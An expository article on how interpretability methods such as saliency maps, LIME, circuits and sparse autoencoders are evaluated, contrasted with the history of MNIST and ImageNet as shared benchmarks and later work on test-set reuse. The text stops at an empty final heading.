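# Measuring Interpretability: Metrics, Standard Tests and the Precedent of MNIST and ImageNet

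## What interpretability methods produce and why they are hard to score

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to find out what a trained model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Its methods produce many forms of explanation, from coloured overlays on photographs to plain sentences, and researchers have proposed many ways to score them without settling on any. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes the field's standards as evolving and proposes its own evaluation framework. Scoring was easier in computer vision, where two public collections of labelled pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and later ImageNet (photographs, mostly of objects), let researchers compare rival methods on a single number.

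An interpretability metric is a rule that turns an explanation into a number meant to measure how good the explanation is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and metrics that researchers use to compare methods. Most machine learning benchmarks rely on ground truth, the correct answers that a metric compares outputs with.

The models in question are mostly neural networks, which calculate in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the results. In a typical image network, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each possible label. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, often millions of them, through repeated small corrections, and nobody writes down what any one weight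 is for.

### Four explanations of one answer

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a husky in snow "dog", and someone asks why. Depending on the method, the explanation may take any of four forms.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heat map over the picture. In the simplest version, a pixel's importance is a derivative. If $S(x)$ is the score for "dog" on picture $x$, the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ gives how fast the score would change with a small change to each pixel. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a coarser method called LIME. It divides the photograph into patches, hides many combinations of them, records the network's output for each combination and fits a small linear model to the results. The patches with large positive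 weights make up the explanation. For the husky, either method might mark the head or the snow.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task, so the explanation resembles a wiring diagram. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced connections inside the image classifier InceptionV1 and report seeing the network build up a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They give more detail on the units that detect curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. They also set all the weights of such a detector by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original.

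Single units are awkward to use in explanations because many respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a few active features from a large dictionary. They then look at the images that activate each feature most and give the feature a short description. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a classifier of aircraft photographs and found several features that matched recognisable parts of an aircraft, though some features still combined unrelated patterns. For the husky, the explanation might be an active feature with the description "furry snout". Such a description is a guess and can be wrong. Han, Kim and Kwak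 (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that the patch where a feature is most active is frequently not the patch that causes the activity. One feature that seemed to represent an open mouth in fact depended on the eyes and nose together.

The explanation may also be a statement about how the network behaves over a whole range of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs it output "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, pose or position. Snow and a light background are different rules, which would give different outputs for an animal on a white beach, and the 60 photographs apparently did not show which one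 the classifier used.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that many papers conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. When the rigged classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", a saliency map that highlights the ears and muzzle would look sensible to most viewers, because that is where a person would look, but it would be false. A map that highlights only the snow would be faithful, but a viewer who did not know about the training photographs might blame a bug in the method.

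Some widely used methods produce convincing maps that have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a classifier trained on ImageNet and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, while recomputing the saliency maps for a photograph of a small bird. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced. An edge detector, which involves no network or training, gives very similar pictures, since the outline that makes such a map persuasive comes from the photograph.

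Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and they look essentially the same even though one is evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". She adds that papers tend to show only the map for the correct label, which hides this similarity. Even careful work can treat an explanation's plausibility as evidence that it is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a picture that Google's Inception network scored as electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and remarked that what the network had picked up on for each label was "quite natural to humans". That remark describes how people judge the explanations and doesn't show that they are accurate about the network.

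Faithfulness, for its part, has no single definition. Jacovi and Goldberg went through the tests in use and found three assumptions underneath them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they work in the same way, so a method should explain both alike.
- On similar inputs a model gives similar outputs if and only if it works in a similar way, so two nearly identical husky photographs with the same output should get nearly identical maps.
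- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the patches marked as important should change the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of these assumptions, and an example from Rudin makes the one about equal predictions look especially weak. In her example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions and wrongly suggest that the first model used race. Two metrics called "faithfulness" may therefore measure different things.

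### The missing answer key

ImageNet supplies a label for the husky photograph, so a metric can immediately check the classifier's output against it. The label does not help in checking an explanation of that output. Two networks may both output "dog", one because of the muzzle and the other because of the snow, so the correct explanation differs even though the photograph and label are the same. No dataset records why a given network gave a given answer, and someone would have to compile a separate dataset for every network.

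Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, show how little a classifier's outputs reveal about its insides. Their method labels single units with concepts. It takes the regions of each picture where a unit is most active (the top 0.5% of its values), compares them with regions that people have marked as "lamp", "leg" or "striped", and divides the overlap by the combined area. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. When they applied a random rotation to the outputs of 256 units in one layer of the classifier AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Yet a following layer can undo the rotation exactly, which leaves the network's outputs, and so its accuracy on any test set, unchanged.

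Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot write the missing answer key by hand. If annotators understood the model well enough to say why it gave an answer, nobody would need an explanation. Annotators can mark the parts of the photograph that show it is a dog, but their marks don't show which parts the network used. A metric based on those marks would reward methods that return human reasons, and it would be most misleading where the network is wrong or is right by accident.

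The ground truth is sometimes known, at least in part. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers so simple that each prediction used at most ten features, which anyone could read off the model. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But the ground truth was available because these models hardly need explaining, and the test doesn't show whether LIME does as well on a model like Inception. The wolf and husky classifier is an intermediate case. Its makers planted the flaw, so they knew the main thing a good explanation should mention, but not the whole mechanism. Later researchers have developed both approaches, using simple models and planting flaws, much further.

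Even with a perfect answer key, a metric would have to score explanations by degree rather than as right or wrong. An explanation simplifies the model, and as Rudin points out, one that matched the model completely would be the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree and call for metrics that can show when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree required presumably depends on what the explanation is for.

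### Several aims under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people mean different things when they ask for interpretability. He finds at least five aims in the literature: trust in a model, hypotheses about cause and effect, confidence that a model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair or ethical decisions. One of his examples is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the extra treatment and the model's predictions for them would have been wrong. An explanation that reveals such a rule helps a hospital worried about new conditions, but it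 is much less useful to a person contesting a refused loan, who needs a reason that applies to their own case and that they can challenge.

Lipton also separates transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model that remains opaque. Circuit analysis is meant to provide transparency, while a saliency map is a post-hoc explanation. He warns that post-hoc methods tuned to satisfy users may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", and he asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to give a specific definition of it.

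In his account, people ask for explanations when the usual metrics, which need only predictions and ground truth, leave out something they care about. An interpretability metric has to quantify that missing thing, which people often struggle to do.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that aims differ and classify evaluation methods instead. They complain that much existing practice amounts to "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguish three levels of evaluation, with the more realistic levels costing more.

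Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter counts the errors. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. A participant might see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with their wolf and husky classifier roughly fits this category. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong because of the background. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned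 snow. The shift is large, but every student saw the explanations in the second round, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of a second look.

Functionally grounded evaluation scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, without involving people. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and it comes closest to the way ImageNet works. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property is a good stand-in for their judgments. Bau and colleagues ran such an experiment to check their overlap score. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's deepest convolutional layer and 37% in its shallowest, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels that people had written. Agreement with raters shows only whether a label describes the pictures. *Artificial Neural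 Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the method doesn't show whether a unit plays any role in the prediction, and that testing this would require removing the unit.

Testing explanations with real users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's output when punctuation is marked, and their decisions would improve. The explanations would score well on an application-grounded metric even though they contain nothing true about how the model reached its output.

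Doshi-Velez and Kim nevertheless wanted shared tests. They called for open repositories like those that already existed for classification, but built from real tasks that need human input, such as clinical cases linked to experts who had agreed to judge the explanations. They expected these to be harder to build than ordinary datasets. Computer vision had relied on the common task framework, in which everyone competes on a public dataset with a stated task, a hidden test set and an impartial score. People could also label the pictures by looking at them. Interpretability has no such labels, its users want different things, and some researchers, including Rudin, deny that the word can have an all-purpose definition. It is unclear whether a shared test can still do for explanations what shared datasets did for image recognition.

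## How MNIST and ImageNet became shared tests

Computer vision adopted the common task framework from research on speech and translation, and each part of the framework prevents a different problem. Without shared training data, a better result may come only from better training pictures, and without a stated task, two groups may be solving different problems. The test data must be separate from the training data, and their answers hidden, because a program that stored every training picture with its label would make no errors on those pictures but be useless on a new one. Automatic scoring keeps judges' tastes out of the result, and open entry lets outsiders show that an unfashionable method works.

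### Speech, translation and an early false start

In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman credits DARPA, the US military's research funder, with inventing the "common task" in the 1980s to get past roadblocks in machine translation and speech recognition. He defines it as a formal quantitative metric and shared training data, with an open competition around them.

Part of DARPA's difficulty was a lack of trust. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs had judged machine translation research prone to "glamor and deceit", and American funding for it almost disappeared. Hardt and Recht (2021) recount in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that money for artificial intelligence was scarce again in the mid-1980s because the field had often promised more than it could deliver. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, responded with stricter evaluation. He enlisted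 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build shared speech datasets and graded his programme by recognition performance on them. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne describes research meant to give the Department of Defense usable technology and says the programmes "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

One product was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 American speakers reading ten sentences each, which came out as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It already had separate training and test portions. Hardt and Recht quote Kenneth Church, a researcher in the field, as saying that Wayne's approach let funders track progress from year to year. Church adds that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

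An earlier public dataset with a test portion had failed to catch on. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers onto punch cards. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, trained a classifier on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Highleyman later offered copies of the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but fewer than 20 may ever have existed. The scans were also poor, at 12 by 12 black or white pixels. A team at the Stanford Research Institute reduced its error to 31.7%, found that people misread 15.7% of the characters, and concluded that the field needed larger and better datasets.

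### MNIST

The digits in MNIST come from two NIST collections of handwriting. About 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the digits that NIST had designated for training, and 500 high school students wrote the test digits, which were substantially harder to read. A classifier trained on the employees' digits and tested on the students' would have had to learn to read digits and also cope with a new population of writers, and a single error rate could not have separated the two problems. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun therefore mixed the collections so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of writers.

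Nobody had preserved the exact steps used to make MNIST, but Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*. The makers of MNIST put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits in each. They then added digits from the employees until each set had 60,000. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a greyscale image of 28 by 28. The dataset was ready by the summer of 1994. Its public version has 60,000 training images but only 10,000 test images, possibly because the full test set was slow to process on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 test images were lost until Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them to check old results.

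The MNIST test set is less balanced than the plan suggests. Students wrote the first 5,001 images, and just 48 employees wrote the remaining 4,999. The employees' digits are clean enough that classifiers make few errors on them, so most of the difference between classifiers' scores comes from the students' half.

MNIST was a loose version of the common task framework. The test images came with their labels, and researchers scored their own methods and published the results. For several years LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. Hardt and Recht reproduce the list as it stood on 2 February 1999. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, got 12.0% of the test digits wrong. Labelling each digit by the most similar training digits lowered the error to 5.0%, and straightening slanted digits beforehand lowered it to 2.4%. Image preparation could therefore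 matter as much as the choice of learning method, and the leaderboard ranked the two in combination.

The lowest error rates came from two competing families of methods, convolutional networks and support vector machines. LeCun's LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so it can detect the same stroke anywhere. Its error was 0.95%, or 0.8% when the training data included artificially distorted digits. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest possible gap between classes, also reached 0.8% with distorted digits. A combination of several smaller LeNets had the lowest error at 0.7%, or ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits than the methods at 0.8%. Support vector methods then took the lead for a time in the early 2000s. The MNIST results showed that linear classifiers were weak, but gave no strong reason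 to prefer neural networks over support vector machines.

Small differences on the list could still be meaningful because every method faced the same digits. Yadav and Bottou give an example in which one classifier gets 200 of the 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. The usual 95% margin on each error rate is nearly 0.3 percentage points, so the two ranges, around 2.0% and 1.7%, overlap. But most of the errors are on digits that both classifiers misread, and those errors cancel out. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of digits that only the first classifier gets wrong and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second gets wrong. The first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

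$$n_{12}-n_{21}\;\ge\;1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}.$$

If one classifier misreads 40 digits that the other reads correctly, and the reverse happens for 10, the difference is 30. The threshold is about 12, so the ranking is secure even though neither error rate is known precisely. Two groups that had each collected their own 10,000 digits could not have drawn that conclusion.

### ImageNet and its annual challenge

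ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. Its makers, including Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei, took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of English synonyms in a hierarchy, with "chair" under "furniture". By August 2014, the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

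For each category, ImageNet's makers sent the WordNet terms to several image search engines. Each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand results, so the makers also ran queries with words from the parent category added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object.

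Workers make mistakes and disagree, so several voted on each picture. At least ten people judged a first sample from each category, and ImageNet's makers used their level of agreement to estimate how many votes the remaining pictures needed. Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five votes, far more than confirming that it showed a cat. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the challenge's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, though later critics have judged the labels more harshly.

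The challenge used a fixed part of this collection: 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The organisers collected new photographs for the test set, 150,000 in the first year and 100,000 afterwards. They modelled the event on PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that began in 2005 and had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Competitors downloaded the test images without labels, ran their classifiers and uploaded their answers to a server. The organisers announced the results at the end of the competition and held a workshop where the most successful teams explained their methods. The challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and, unlike MNIST, had every part of the common task framework.

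Labelling only one object per photograph saved money but created a problem for scoring. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier cannot know which of the two the label refers to. The organisers therefore let each classifier name five categories and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. If $C_i$ is the label of image $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 when the classifier's $j$-th guess equals $C_i$ and 1 otherwise, the top-5 error over $N$ images is

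$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}.$$

Suppose the test set had two photographs. For the photograph of a strawberry and an apple, which is labelled strawberry, a classifier returns apple, strawberry, fig, lemon and pineapple. The values of $d$ are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, so the photograph counts as correct. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the classifier returns malamute, Eskimo dog, timber wolf, white wolf and collie. All five values are 1, so the photograph counts as an error, however close the guesses were. The top-5 error is therefore 50%. If only the first guess counted, it would be 100%. On the real test, which has 1,000 categories, five random guesses per photograph would give an error of 99.5%.

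At first the organisers also computed the error for the first guess alone, and another error that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three metrics ranked the entries in the same order, so there was little reason to argue for one over another, and from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error.

### Falling errors and a change of method

Russakovsky and colleagues list every team's result for the first five years. The errors below are for entries that used only the training data the organisers provided.

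| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Deep convolutional network | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several deep convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% | 13.0% |
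| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper and wider convolutional network | 6.7% | 7.3% |

Some of the categories changed in 2011 and again in 2012, so the first rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones. The test stayed the same from 2012 to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015, with a network called ResNet, and to 2.25% in 2017, the competition's last year. It gives a trained person's error as about 5%.

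The SuperVision team, made up of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, built the network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million adjustable weights and learned directly from the red, green and blue values of the pixels. In the other leading systems of 2012, people had designed the early stages, such as a summary of the edge directions around each point, and only the last stage learned from data. The teams in second, third and fourth place had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, and AlexNet's was almost ten percentage points below second place.

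Researchers quickly adopted deep convolutional networks, which the vast majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. Participation also grew, from 21 teams in the first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Some of the shift came from newcomers who already favoured neural networks, but established groups also changed their approach. The University of Oxford's team finished third in 2012 with hand-designed features and second in 2014 with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers. Russakovsky and colleagues note that methods based on Fisher vectors, a way of summarising hand-designed features, performed strongly in all five years. However, these methods stopped winning.

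This is good evidence that the challenge changed what researchers did, because the timing is close and the entries are on record. It is weaker evidence that the field would have kept neglecting neural networks without the challenge, since a large enough advantage would probably have become clear somewhere. The challenge made the advantage visible in one week, on a test whose terms supporters of the older methods had already accepted.

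### Data, processors and older ideas

Little in AlexNet's basic design was new in 2012. LeNet-5 had used the convolutional layout on digits in the 1990s, and Hardt and Recht recognise the same layout in an optical reading machine that Highleyman patented decades earlier. They also trace the training procedure, which makes repeated small corrections, to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957. AlexNet also used a newer technique, dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

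Graphics processors (GPUs), chips built to do many simple calculations at once, made the old ideas practical at a new scale, and the Toronto team trained its network on them. But GPUs were available to everyone, and a faster chip was not enough by itself to produce a winner. In 2011 a team from the University of Amsterdam had used a GPU to train a support vector machine. The team won the part of the challenge on locating objects, but its best classification entry had an error of 31.0%.

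The contribution of data is harder to isolate, because ImageNet was both the test and the training data. Besides showing which method was better, it helped make one of them better, since a network with 60 million weights needs many examples and PASCAL VOC had far too few. Russakovsky and colleagues say that so much training data, together with GPUs and an efficient program, made it possible to learn directly from pixels.

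AlexNet's error fell from 16.4% to 15.3% when the team also trained it on further ImageNet pictures, a gain of about one point. By comparison, it beat rivals trained on the same data by ten points. Extra data also helped in the challenge's object detection task, in which a system must find every object in a scene and is scored by mean average precision, where higher is better. The Amsterdam team's 2013 system scored 22.6% with that year's training data and 26.3% with the larger 2014 set. Its improved 2014 system scored 32.0% on the same larger set. The extra data therefore added about four points, and a year of work on the method added nearly six. The winning score rose by 21.3 points between the two years, which Russakovsky and colleagues attribute to better algorithms and not just to additional data.

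That conclusion holds for adding data to a collection that was already large. We can't infer from it whether AlexNet would have beaten the older methods on 20,000 pictures, and the near tie between LeNet and support vector machines on MNIST suggests that it might not have. Most likely, the method needed both the GPUs and a dataset of ImageNet's size, and the competition then led other people to adopt it.

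### What researchers use them for now

MNIST no longer separates good image classifiers from one another. Hardt and Recht report that a wide range of convolutional networks easily get below 0.5% error, and that the best ones fail only on a few very odd digits. Researchers still use MNIST to try out ideas, even when their subject is not digit recognition, because it is small, familiar and quick to run. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), a robotics work, uses it to test networks that reconstruct images, and recommends it as a way to compare designs without acquiring a large dataset. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) uses MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, in experiments on probabilistic neural networks.

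ImageNet's main practical use is pre-training. An engineer with few labelled examples of something outside the 1,000 categories can adapt a network that has already learned useful features from ImageNet to classify it. Most researchers now use "ImageNet" to mean the 2012 challenge data, which are a rather odd sample of the whole collection. Well over 100 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and only three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Networks trained on those data have also become standard subjects for interpretability research, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps.

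### Conditions for a working shared test

Both datasets had an answer key that people could write without knowing anything about the classifiers. Anyone who can read can label a digit, and most people can say whether a photograph shows a whippet after reading a definition. Labelling ImageNet still took about 49,000 people in 167 countries, but they did it once, and the same key could then be used to test every later method. Even a slightly richer question makes an answer key much more work to write. For the detection task, the organisers needed to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 60,000 validation and test images. Asking about every kind in every image would have taken 80 times as much work as giving 150,000 images one label each, so they devised a hierarchy of questions in which a single "no" could rule out, for example, all animals.

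Scoring took almost no work once the answer key existed, because a program could compare it with a list of answers, without expert judges or experiments on users. Researchers could therefore check every small change to a method, as Church saw them do in speech recognition, and the challenge's organisers could accept 123 entries in 2014 without selecting among them.

The task was also hard enough to separate methods, but not so hard that nobody could do it. Some of Highleyman's characters were illegible even to people, which limited how well any machine could do. The ImageNet entries of 2010 ranged from 28.2% to 78.7% error, so it was clear which approaches were ahead. With 100,000 test images, even the gap of less than one point between first and second place in 2014 was statistically significant at the 99.9% level. As methods improve, a test becomes less able to separate them. This happened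 to MNIST long before researchers stopped reporting results on it, and to the ImageNet classification contest by 2017.

Finally, people outside the field cared about the score. Wayne had a military sponsor who wanted working speech recognition, MNIST's makers were working on machines that read documents, and the ImageNet organisers wanted software that could search and caption photographs. A lower error rate plausibly meant a better product, and managers could understand the error rate without knowing what a convolutional network was. NEC, IBM and Xerox entered the first ImageNet challenge in 2010. By 2014 Google, Microsoft and Adobe were competing as well, and Google's team won.

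## What scores on shared datasets did and did not show

The falling error rates on ImageNet show that each year's best classifier got more of one set of photographs right. People often took them as evidence that machines were learning to recognise objects in general. A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark's construct validity as how well its data and metric represent the task.

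Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark like a psychological test. An intelligence test records answers to particular puzzles, and a psychologist needs further assumptions to conclude anything about a person's general ability. ImageNet likewise records answers to particular photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three conclusions that researchers draw from those answers:

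- Generalisation: the classifier would make about as many errors on new photographs from the same source.
- Extrapolation: good performance on ImageNet carries over to other collections of pictures.
- Conceptualisation: progress on ImageNet is progress on image classification as such.

Using a test score to judge how well a classifier generalises requires the fewest assumptions. The score is a good guide if the test pictures are a large random sample from the source and nobody used them to build the classifier. After years of competition on the same pictures, researchers had good reason to doubt the second condition.

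### New test sets for old classifiers

If a team trains twenty versions of a network and publishes the one with the lowest test error, its score is partly luck, because that version may just happen to suit the test pictures. If hundreds of teams do this for a decade, published errors can keep falling while classifiers get no better on new pictures. This is overfitting to the test set, and it can happen without anyone cheating. ImageNet was particularly exposed because most papers tested networks on the same validation pictures used to develop them, instead of on the competition's hidden test set.

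In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new test sets they built for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each picture, following instructions based on the original ones. The researchers mixed in original validation pictures so they could measure how readily workers accepted them and choose new pictures that workers accepted about as readily. The new sets had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

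Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's top prediction matched the label.

| Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
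| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

These are large losses. On the more lenient top-5 measure, the best network fell from 96% to 90%, roughly what the competition's winners scored five years earlier. But the networks' ranking hardly changed, and the leaders that swapped places had started with nearly equal scores.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a network's error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ its error on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the errors it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures chosen in the old way and in the new way. Then

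$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{different pictures}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. Overfitting is harder to separate from a difference in the pictures, but it should leave a pattern. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so overfitting should have cost them the most. They actually lost slightly less. Across all the networks, the ImageNet results lie close to the line

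$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%,$$

so each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot reveal overfitting that costs every network the same amount.

The researchers think the new pictures were probably just a little harder. To test how much that could matter, they assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand. In the version described so far, an average of 73% of workers had accepted each picture, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When the average was 85%, accuracy was only 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. A seemingly minor rule about which correctly labelled pictures to keep therefore moved the scores by 14 points,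 about the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the convolutional networks after AlexNet. Claims that a network has beaten people on ImageNet are fragile because they depend on absolute scores.

Yadav and Bottou could run a cleaner test with the 50,000 lost MNIST digits, because those digits came from the same pool as the 10,000 that everyone had used. A version of LeNet-5 got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 1.08% of the lost ones. A support vector machine's error rate rose from 1.47% to 1.80%, and that of the best model they tried rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets. The exceptions were models with nearly equal scores, such as two modern networks with error rates of 0.37% and 0.41% on the official digits and 0.53% and 0.51% on the lost ones. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reuse does make a test set less reliable, but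 to a much smaller degree than people had feared, and that a change in the kind of data is much more dangerous.

### Why a ranking can outlast the scores

VGG-19 and AlexNet both scored more than 12 points lower on the new ImageNet pictures than on the original ones, but VGG-19's lead barely changed, from 17.7 points to 17.9. The original test therefore correctly showed which model was better, which is mostly what a researcher needs to know when choosing a method to build on. It was less useful to an engineer deciding whether a classifier is safe to install, because that requires the actual error rate.

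Part of the reason is that when two classifiers are tested on the same digits, the errors they share cancel out of the comparison. Yadav and Bottou show that this advantage grows as the digits are reused. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the first is worse, even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons on the same digits. Estimates of each classifier's own error rate become unreliable much sooner. After only 50 experiments, the margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate widens to half a percentage point either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from the second's 1.7%.

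Recht and colleagues add a simple model of why harder pictures lower every score but keep the order. Each network has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, a network's accuracy is

$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

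If all pictures are equally difficult, so that $\sigma=0$, two networks with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 93% and 84% on a test with $\mu=0$. On a harder test with $\mu=0.5$, they score 84% and 69%. Both get worse, the order stays the same, and the gap widens, much as it did on the real test sets. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that pictures hard for one network are hard for all of them. If instead one method has trouble with fur and another with poor lighting, a new test set can reverse the ranking.

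### Other pictures and other tasks

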